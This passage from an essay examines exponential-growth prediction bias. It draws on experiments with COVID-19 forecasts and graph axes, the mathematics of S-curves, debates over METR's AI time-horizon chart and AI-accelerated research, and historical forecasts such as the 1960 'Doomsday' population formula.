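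In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures in the times of COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar asked participants to predict the spread of the disease and rewarded them for accuracy. Participants still predicted a path that curved upwards less than the actual one. The bias was greater in countries at a later stage of the epidemic, so longer exposure to exponential growth did not obviously teach people to expect it, though the countries may have differed in other ways.

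Lammers and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often imagine steady growth and that American cases were in fact doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week then curved more like the real figures. The sentences included both a warning about the bias and the doubling time, so the experiment can't show which helped.

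The other remedy allows a cleaner comparison because all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time before estimating the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who estimated only the final number. A doubling time is evidently more useful when people work through the doublings one by one. In both experiments, the participants who received help also became more supportive of social distancing.

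Earlier researchers had found the bias difficult to correct, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that a frightening epidemic made people more ready to learn. Schonger and Sele describe the evidence on teaching as mixed, with some studies finding partial improvement and others almost none. Lammers and colleagues say the bias also appears among people with more mathematical training or experience of growth processes.

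### Awareness and confidence

The bias is well known. In a legend dating back to at least the 13th century, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The ruler agrees before realising that the total is more than 18 quintillion grains. Schonger and Sele tested whether their students knew of the bias by showing them the 26 percent question again and asking how most others had answered it. Among those who had estimated case numbers from the growth rate, 83 percent thought that the others had answered too low. Since 90 percent had answered too low themselves, at least 73 percent of the group both made the error and expected it in others.

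Schonger and Sele conclude that people have to notice that a process is exponential and then calculate instead of relying on intuition. They name three misconceptions that make exponential growth harder to notice: that all growth is either linear or exponential, that growth without an upper limit must be exponential, and that exponential growth is always fast. Kurzweil's contrast between linear and exponential views can encourage the first. In a footnote, Schonger and Sele add that S-curves may describe most such processes better in the long run.

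Awareness of other people's errors may not be enough, because people tend to trust their own answers. Lammers and colleagues report, citing work by Levy and Tasoff among others, that people are too confident in their ability to predict change. Confidence is particularly high among those who know least about exponential growth and consistently apply linear thinking, perhaps because a simple rule always produces an answer and gives no sign when that answer is wrong. If so, these people are the least likely to see a reason to calculate, even though they most need to.

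Knowing about the bias can also lead people to expect it where it is weak. Of the students who had estimated the time to a million cases, 66 percent thought most of the others had overestimated it. Only 42 percent of those who saw the growth rate and 21 percent of those who saw the doubling time had done so.

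## Experiments on reading growth from graphs

People usually see technological trends as charts, so it matters whether graphs correct the errors people make with bare numbers. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested both in 1975, and their participants did better with the numbers, according to *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022). Later researchers varied the axis, the scatter of the points and the way participants answered, which helps show where the error comes from.

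### Noisy points and quadratic curves

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. The trend was linear or exponential, the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and the points either lay exactly on the trend or were scattered around it. Some participants answered by pointing to a position and others by giving a number.

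Participants continued linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. They continued noisy exponential trends too low, even when they answered by pointing instead of giving a number, so the difficulty isn't only in naming large numbers. They did well when the exponential curve had no noise, and Dehaene (2025), in the lecture course *La perception des graphiques*, reports that adults perceive the growth of such curves properly with either way of answering.

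That result counts against the idea that people extend straight lines, because a straight line misses a clean exponential as badly as a noisy one. Ciccione and colleagues explain their data with a model in which an observer picks the most likely type of curve for the points, but occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic, a curve that grows with the square of time.

An exponential is easy to mistake for a quadratic. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially from 1 to 8 over the stretch shown, which is three doublings. A quadratic through its first, middle and last points stays within about 0.25 of it, or 3 percent of the plot's height, so a little scatter hides the difference. After another stretch of the same length, the exponential reaches 64 and the quadratic only 28. A straight line that continues the exponential's final slope reaches 25, so a low answer alone can't show whether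 a participant had a quadratic or a straight line in mind.

An earlier experiment by Ciccione and Dehaene, which Dehaene describes in the same lectures, separates the two more directly. Participants continued straight, kinked, quadratic and wavy lines that all had the same slope at the right-hand edge. Their answers varied with the type of curve, whereas merely extending that slope would have given the same answer every time.

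The quadratic explanation resembles Jones's old proposal that people fit simple polynomials to growing series, which Timmers and Wagenaar rejected for lists of numbers. If the quadratic explanation is right for graphs, people expect each year to add more than the last and still forecast far too little. Their error would then not come from the linear expectation that Kurzweil describes.

### One outbreak on four axes

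In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues changed the axis but kept the data the same. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers, recruited through social media, the first 20 days of an invented virus and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The five viruses they used grew by an average of 31 to 38 percent a day, and the correct answers were between 2,000 and 10,000. To imitate the coronavirus, they made growth slow from 100 percent on the first day to between 22 and 29 percent on the last.

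Each participant saw every virus on four plots, with a linear or logarithmic axis that ended at 1,000 or 10,000 cases. Hutzler and colleagues describe the taller axis as placing the outbreak in the context of a more advanced epidemic. They had in mind charts from early 2020 on which British cases looked flat because the axis was scaled to fit Italy's. On the tall linear axis, the slowest virus stayed within the bottom 3 percent of the plot and the fastest within the bottom 8 percent. The scale made the growth look negligible, just as rescaling a plot moves the apparent knee of an exponential.

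For the two slowest viruses, participants underestimated less on logarithmic axes than on linear ones, and at 31 percent growth their estimates were close to correct. For the three fastest, they underestimated most on the tall linear axis and did about as well on the short linear axis as on the logarithmic ones. Choosing a sensible range for a linear axis can therefore achieve part of what a logarithmic scale does for fast growth.

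The good result at 31 percent may make the logarithmic axis look more helpful than it is. The correct answers differed by a factor of five, so people who gave much the same answer for every virus could have been right about the slowest and too low on all the others. Hutzler and colleagues had also explained logarithmic scales to everyone beforehand, which newspapers seldom do.

### Misreading a logarithmic axis

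Studies disagreed about whether logarithmic axes help, and Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues suspected in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) that the answer depends on the task. They analysed answers from 95 students in Vilnius, 47 of foreign languages and 48 of computer science. Each student saw one chart of invented daily coronavirus cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. On the chart, Spain had a large early outbreak, the Czech Republic a large later one, and Finland a small one. The table gives the share of correct answers to the first four questions.

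| Question | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Did Spain's daily cases rise more between days 4 and 5 or between days 6 and 7? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change from day 3 to day 7? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow more like Spain's or more like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The error on the first question comes from the unlabelled minor tick marks between 100 and 1,000. The halfway point between those values on a logarithmic axis is √(100 × 1,000), or about 316. Many students read the point as 500, as though the marks were evenly spaced. On the second question, 52 percent of those with the logarithmic axis thought the two increases were equal. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal percentage increases, but the question was about the number of cases.

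People shown the logarithmic chart could answer the fourth question without reading any values, because the Czech line ran parallel to the Spanish one. On the linear chart, the early Czech outbreak looked more like the small Finnish one.

The fifth question asked students to estimate Czech cases on day 10, and the correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, language students answered 282 on average and computer science students 414. With the logarithmic axis, the answers were too high. They averaged 756 cases more than the linear-axis answers in the paper's regression, which implies a mean of about 1,100. As a ratio, this overestimate is nearly as large as the underestimate with the linear axis.

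Misread tick marks can explain some of the overestimate. A student who assumed the marks were evenly spaced would read the height for 640 as about 825, and would read too high anywhere between two labels. But the mean of 1,100 is above the chart's top label, so some students must also have drawn the line too steeply or given very large numbers.

### Training and mathematical education

Before any training, the computer science students were no more accurate than the language students, although they were more confident and found the tasks easier. On the first question, 62 percent of the computer science students and 31 percent of the language students made the tick-mark error with the logarithmic axis, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ciccione and colleagues, by contrast, used a much larger sample and found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated growth less.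 Melnik-Leroy and colleagues object that Ciccione's team measured mathematical knowledge with a subjective questionnaire instead of comparing courses of study.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave all the students two slides of instruction. Those with the logarithmic axis learned that each main label was ten times the one before and that the marks between were unevenly spaced. Those with the linear axis learned that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and that they should allow for this when comparing the three lines. The students then answered the same questions using charts with more labels and gridlines.

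On the logarithmic axis, the share of computer science students who correctly read Spain's cases on day 6 rose from 35 to 89 percent, but the share of language students who did so rose only from 50 to 58 percent. On the linear axis, the share of students who expected Czech cases to follow Spain's rose from 61 to 93 percent. The average estimate for day 10 rose to 615 among the computer science students, which was almost correct, and to 406 among the language students.

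These gains probably overstate what the students learned. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it retested students on the data and questions they had just seen. Inviting students to change their answers also hinted that those answers might be wrong. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues ask whether the content of the slides helped or the slides simply made people look more carefully.

### The advice to use a logarithmic scale

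The economist Irving Fisher recommended logarithmic charts in 1917, writing, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads". LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) quotes him and disagrees, saying that even specialised scientists do not get used to the scale.

Most of the evidence supports a narrower version of Fisher's advice. Robinson (2022), in *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale*, asked people to continue drawing exponential trends. When growth was fast, they drew the curve much too low on a linear axis and did better on a logarithmic one. But their estimates of large values from the logarithmic axis were less accurate because of rounding and anchoring, which means staying too close to a reference value. A logarithmic axis doesn't always improve prediction, either. Melnik-Leroy and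 colleagues cite an experiment in which people using one had more trouble with both describing and predicting.

Even for telling curves apart, neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale is consistently better. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) tested this by showing people sets of 20 small plots and having them pick the one that looked most different. Each scale had a slight advantage for some combinations of curves.

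The logarithmic scale helps with prediction because people tend to extend graphs in straight lines, and a straight line on that scale means a constant percentage growth rate. This habit made their answers too low on the linear axis, but on the logarithmic one it will make them too high if growth is about to slow.

Small reading errors also matter more on a logarithmic chart. If the chart covers ten powers of ten, drawing the line too high by 5 percent of the chart's height multiplies the forecast by about three. The same mistake shifts the date when the trend reaches a given level by about 1.7 doubling times, which is a milder error. The chart is therefore safer for judging when a trend will reach some level than how high it will be in a given year.

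Dehaene recommends densely labelled logarithmic axes and suggests drawing the best-fitting exponential over noisy points. The labels address the tick-mark problem. The fitted curve would probably raise forecasts, but whoever draws it has already assumed that the growth is exponential.

### From epidemics to technology

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whether growth would continue. Hutzler and colleagues, for example, generated all 30 days of each outbreak in advance and programmed the growth to continue. Technology forecasters have to judge for themselves whether growth will continue.

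Fansher and colleagues came closer to that task by using real American case counts. In late March 2020, and again on 7 April, they showed people five recent totals in a line graph, a table or the text of a news article, and asked for forecasts three, six and nine days ahead. In the March experiment they excluded 400 of 1,198 participants for making impossible forecasts, such as a fall in a running total.

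| Date forecast | Average forecast | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 141,000 | 166,000 |
| 2 April | 207,000 | 248,000 |
| 5 April | 270,000 | 341,000 |
| 10 April | 476,000 | 506,000 |
| 13 April | 602,000 | 591,000 |
| 16 April | 752,000 | 678,000 |

The March forecasts look like linear thinking. They rise by 66,000 and then 63,000 between the forecast dates, while actual cases rose by 82,000 and then 93,000. In April the pattern reversed. The average forecasts rise by 126,000 and then 150,000, which is compound growth of about 25 percent every three days, but actual growth had slowed to a nearly constant 85,000 or so between dates. About half the participants still answered too low for the last two dates, so large overestimates by others raised the average.

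Fansher and colleagues consider two explanations for the change: that the April data looked less exponential, and that weeks of news coverage had made people more alert to exponential growth. If the second is right, people had learned to expect exponential growth just as it stopped. In both experiments, people shown a table made more accurate forecasts than those shown a graph, but the graph made people more confident.

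Professional forecasters can also use a spreadsheet, which compounds 26 percent a day correctly even if its user's intuitions are wrong. The computer science students' poor first answers suggest that training doesn't protect people when they estimate by eye. This matters for offhand predictions like Watson's at the 2003 conference, but much less for calculated forecasts, where the error is more likely to come from a wrong growth rate or a wrong guess about when growth will slow.

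None of these experiments tested people on a technology trend. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas illustrated logarithmic axes with forty years of hard-drive capacity, but tested people on simulated data. The epidemic forecasts covered days, and everyone knew what to count, whereas technology forecasts often cover decades and people disagree about what to measure. A more direct test would show people part of a real technology's record, such as hard-drive capacity up to 2000, and compare their forecasts with what happened next. It would have to include technologies whose growth stalled as well as those that kept growing.

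## What early data can tell about the shape of a curve

A spreadsheet can extend an exponential correctly, but the forecaster must first decide whether the growth is exponential. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which looks much the same at the start. Comparing the equations of the two curves shows how long they stay similar.

### The gap at a tenth of the ceiling

Take a logistic curve with ceiling K, initial growth rate r and inflection point at time t₀, and write x for e^(r(t − t₀)). Its height is

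L = Kx / (1 + x)

Long before the inflection point x is tiny, so 1 + x is almost 1 and the curve almost coincides with the exponential

E = Kx

The S-curve has then reached a share p = L/K = x/(1 + x) of its ceiling. Dividing the S-curve by the exponential gives

L/E = 1/(1 + x) = 1 − p

An S-curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. It is 1 percent lower at 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent lower at 10 percent, and 50 percent lower at the inflection point. The growth rate falls by the same percentage, from r to r(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the doubling time is therefore only 11 percent longer than at the start.

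The table compares three quantities that have grown almost identically so far. It measures time in initial doubling times.

| | Today | After 5 doubling times | After 10 doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 91 | 762 | 990 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 99 | 2,424 | 9,110 |
| No ceiling | 100 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

Today's values on the two curves are within 9 percent of each other, and most measurements of technology are less accurate than that. The forecaster also has to estimate the matching exponential's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate removes much of the shortfall.

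Data from further up a curve help show its shape only if they are precise enough. Modis's S-curve of historical milestones and the matching exponential should by now differ by a factor of two, but nobody can measure a milestone's importance precisely enough to settle his dispute with Kurzweil.

### METR's time horizon

The same dispute arose in 2026 over the most cited chart of AI progress, published by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the chart's method.

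METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

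chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This curve is also logistic, but it relates success to task length for a single system, so its shape is not evidence of whether h will level off over the years. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes h as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50 percent success rate. It is not the time for which an AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

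The first version of the chart showed the best systems' horizon doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and recalculated the doubling times, given here in days with 95 percent intervals where METR reported them.

| Systems released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
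| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth looks faster in recent years on both suites, but the new tasks also changed earlier estimates. They lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The choice of starting year greatly affects a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take five more doublings. At 196 days per doubling, AI would get there in the summer of 2028, but at 89 days it would get there in early 2027. Kwa and colleagues' naive extrapolation gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

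### How well METR can measure it

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about half the estimate to more than twice it. At its inflection point, an S-curve is half as high as the exponential it first followed, and a single measurement this uncertain couldn't reliably detect even that gap. The trend is more certain than any single point, because the systems attempt largely the same tasks and so share much of the error. But the trend is also consistent with the early part of an S-curve. If the horizon were following one and had reached a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time would have lengthened from 196 days to about 218, which is still inside METR's interval for the period since 2019.

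The problem gets worse near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate also depends heavily on modelling choices that could reasonably have been different. A research note by METR (2026) shows that it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. When METR counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

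METR had also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a term that inflated recent horizons by up to 20 percent, which it corrected in March. The human times are uncertain too. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the other times are estimates.

Equal steps on the chart may also not stand for equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI relates to human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system that can do three-minute tasks needs little improvement to do half-hour ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much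 harder, although both steps are tenfold and have the same height on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth of the horizon. When they plotted their estimates of the systems' ability directly, without converting them into minutes, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's. This supports reading the chart as evidence that ability is improving, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate. But they warn that the relationship could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR has now. If so, a bend in a future chart might come from the conversion into minutes.

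In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps the chart current, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Above that level, METR could not have distinguished a plateau from a burst of growth.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The systems did worse on work that needed judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they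 produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already passed its fastest point. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025.

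They don't state the ceiling, but the date of the inflection point implies one, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. The systems on either side of that date had horizons of 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, in April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, in July), so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the raw horizons, so an error of ten minutes counts the same whether the true value is five minutes or 170. The early systems have horizons of a few minutes or less, so the curve can miss them completely while adding almost nothing to the total error.

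For example, a logistic curve with their inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an initial doubling time of 75 days comes within 14 minutes of every 2025 system in their data. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the curve gives about seven seconds, while METR's estimate on the same tasks was 5.4 minutes, about fifty times as long. That error is huge on a logarithmic scale, but a fit in raw minutes gives it less weight than the curve's error for Grok 4. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or so of data, despite the more than five years of growth before it.

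Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR minimised a different quantity. They also scored the curves only on the data used to fit them, which favours a curve with an extra parameter.

Their second model has a better rationale. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", which means training models to work through problems step by step and began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off, much as Kurzweil's successive technologies do. The basic language model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. Growth then stops unless another breakthrough arrives, but as Ge and colleagues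 say, that is built into the model, and the data cannot rule out a third S-curve.

### The systems that came next

METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but their data did not include it. The model's horizon on the same task suite was 289 minutes, well above the implied ceiling.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the implied ceiling of about 200 minutes. Even allowing for METR's measurement problems, the horizon exceeds that ceiling, since the lower end of the interval is 5 hours and the estimate without public tasks is about 7 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and Mythos Preview in May, when the horizon reached about 16 hours.

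The new results also exceeded METR's original trend. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at the old rate, doubling every seven months, it would have been just under four hours by late February. Ge and colleagues' second model was also too low, since its projections are similar to METR's exponential until July 2026.

In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses the failed forecast as his main example of people announcing a levelling off too soon, ranking it above United Nations birth-rate projections and a series of solar power forecasts. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that we can't infer from this when one will end. His criticism is fair to the first curve but less fair to the paper as a whole, because Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show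 how fragile such forecasts are, which their own forecast ended up illustrating.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus warns of the opposite mistake, assuming that fast early growth will continue, which he calls the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double in weight in its first four months, but a seven-pound newborn that kept doubling at that rate would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. Marcus suggests that several things could slow AI, such as shortages of energy and chips, and reliance on methods that work in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but may not work elsewhere.

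The comparison with a growing baby shows that the doubling must stop, but not when. People know when babies stop growing because they have seen adults, and nobody has seen a finished version of AI. Marcus also objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard. Horizons on METR's tasks are shorter at 80 percent success, but METR replies to such objections that they have followed a very similar trend.

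### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For a trend that nobody can explain, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current trend in AI to 2019, so after seven years he would expect another seven, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

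The 22 percent comes from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted a years. It will end within s more years only if the share of its life already over is greater than a/(a + s). A random moment falls that late with a probability of

1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the chance is 2/9, or 22 percent. It reaches one half when s equals a, so the median is seven more years.

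The calculation corresponds to a Pareto distribution with α = 1, where the chance that a trend of age a survives another s years is (a/(a + s))^α. Seven years is then the median remaining life, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Under the rule as worded, the average is seven years, which would require α = 2. The median would then be only 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent, nearly double the 22 percent for α = 1. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI.

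The starting date matters as much. If the trend began with the faster growth of 2024, it was about two years old in early 2026, and the chance of its ending within two more years was one half. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance was one in eight. The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or speeding up. METR's seven-month doubling trend may have ended by speeding up in 2024.

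People also don't look at trends at random moments. They write about a trend when it has become impressive, which for an S-curve may be close to its steepest part. That would make an early end more likely than the rule suggests. The rule is mainly useful against unsupported confidence that the end is near. It doesn't give forecasters a reason to ignore what they know about chips, electricity or training data.

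### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The most famous overestimate from curve fitting concerned world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted this formula to population estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. In the equation X′ = gX^φ, which gives hyperbolic growth when φ is greater than 1, the formula corresponds to a φ of about 2, so the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the population. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained this by arguing that people work together against natural limits, so a larger population overcomes them better and grows faster.

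The table compares the formula with modern estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Thirty years after publication, the real population was still slightly ahead of the formula, so the total alone still supported the forecast. But the formula also requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.4 percent by 2000. That agrees with Sandberg's date of about 1970 for the end of the hyperbolic trend. The departure from the formula was visible in the growth rate some twenty years before it was visible in the total.

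On the forecast date, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The forecast failed because the feedback stopped working, and more people and better technology no longer produced faster growth. As people became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception, they chose smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have fewer than two and a half. Data from before 1960 could not have shown this change, because it had not yet happened in most of the world.

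Lindy's Law would have done badly here too. After nearly two thousand years of data, it would have implied a less than 1 percent chance that the trend would end within 15 years. A demographer who knew that birth rates had already fallen in Europe had good reason to give a much higher figure.

### Feedback from AI into AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same kind of feedback. If better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises as AI improves, and a curve fitted to past data will underestimate later progress. In 2026, METR staff tried to measure this effect inside Anthropic by spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees.

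METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

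These figures are less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another limitation is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

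Even if the doubling is real, it does not establish hyperbolic growth. It also fits a single switch between two exponentials, like the switches in Hanson's history of the economy. In hyperbolic growth, the rate keeps rising as AI improves, so we would need at least a third period, with a still higher rate, to begin to tell the two apart. METR's shrinking doubling times point toward hyperbolic growth, but the new training methods that Ge and colleagues describe could explain them without any feedback.

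The feedback also has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the writer and technologist Naam estimated that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, an improvement of 1 percent leads to a further improvement of f percent, then f² percent, and so on. If f reached 1, the later improvements would not shrink. If f is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − f) percent. A loop five to ten times too weak has an f of 0.1 to 0.2, so the later rounds together add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain. Naam made this estimate before METR published its assessment, which suggests a stronger effect, and he says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

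In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, partly from OpenAI's figures, that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

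METR's formula can turn these rates into rough time horizons, if we use the geometric middle of each range as the task length. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is far below the 16 hours on METR's chart in May, but the horizon doubles about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Estimating it means extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. Still, the slow rise fits Naam's claim that reliable performance on real research is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

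## Past technology forecasts and how they turned out

Much of the case that people underestimate technology rests on stories about failed forecasts. The best-known stories are about the human genome, the mobile phone and the aeroplane. In each, someone well informed expected a long wait shortly before the effort succeeded. These stories show that such errors happen, but not how often, because nobody collects the stories at random. A few researchers have produced better evidence by scoring every forecast on an old list.

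### The genome, the mobile phone and the aeroplane

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, began in October 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in April 2003. Kurzweil's account of it differs between his 2001 essay and his 2005 book, and it also varies across his talks and interviews. In his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he says the sceptics thought they were winning at year 10 of 15. In later talks and interviews, he says that the project had sequenced 1 percent of the genome at its halfway point and that critics therefore expected it to take 700 years, although 1 percent is only about seven doublings short of 100 percent.

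The dates don't fit. Year ten ended in October 2000, four months after the project had announced a working draft of about 90 percent of the genome, so sceptics had little reason to feel vindicated then. The halfway point was April 1998. That October, Francis Collins and colleagues published the project's new five-year plan in *Science* and reported that about 180 million letters of human sequence, or 6 percent, were finished. The project had probably passed 1 percent in 1996 or 1997.

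The point about doublings still holds after these corrections. Going from 6 percent to 100 takes 4.1 doublings, and the project did it in four and a half years. The story attributes linear thinking to unnamed critics, but the people running the project had never assumed a constant rate. Their first plan put maps and cheaper sequencing methods at the start and most of the sequencing at the end, so a tiny percentage halfway through was roughly what they intended. Their 15-year forecast allowed for better machines but was still two and a half years too long.

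The mobile phone story is less well documented. In one version, the telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey around 1980 how many Americans would have a mobile phone in 2000. McKinsey said 900,000, and the real number was 109 million. In the best-known early account, an October 1999 article in *The Economist*, the 900,000 figure is for the whole world, which would make the forecast too low by a factor of about 800 instead of 120. The study does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check which version is right.

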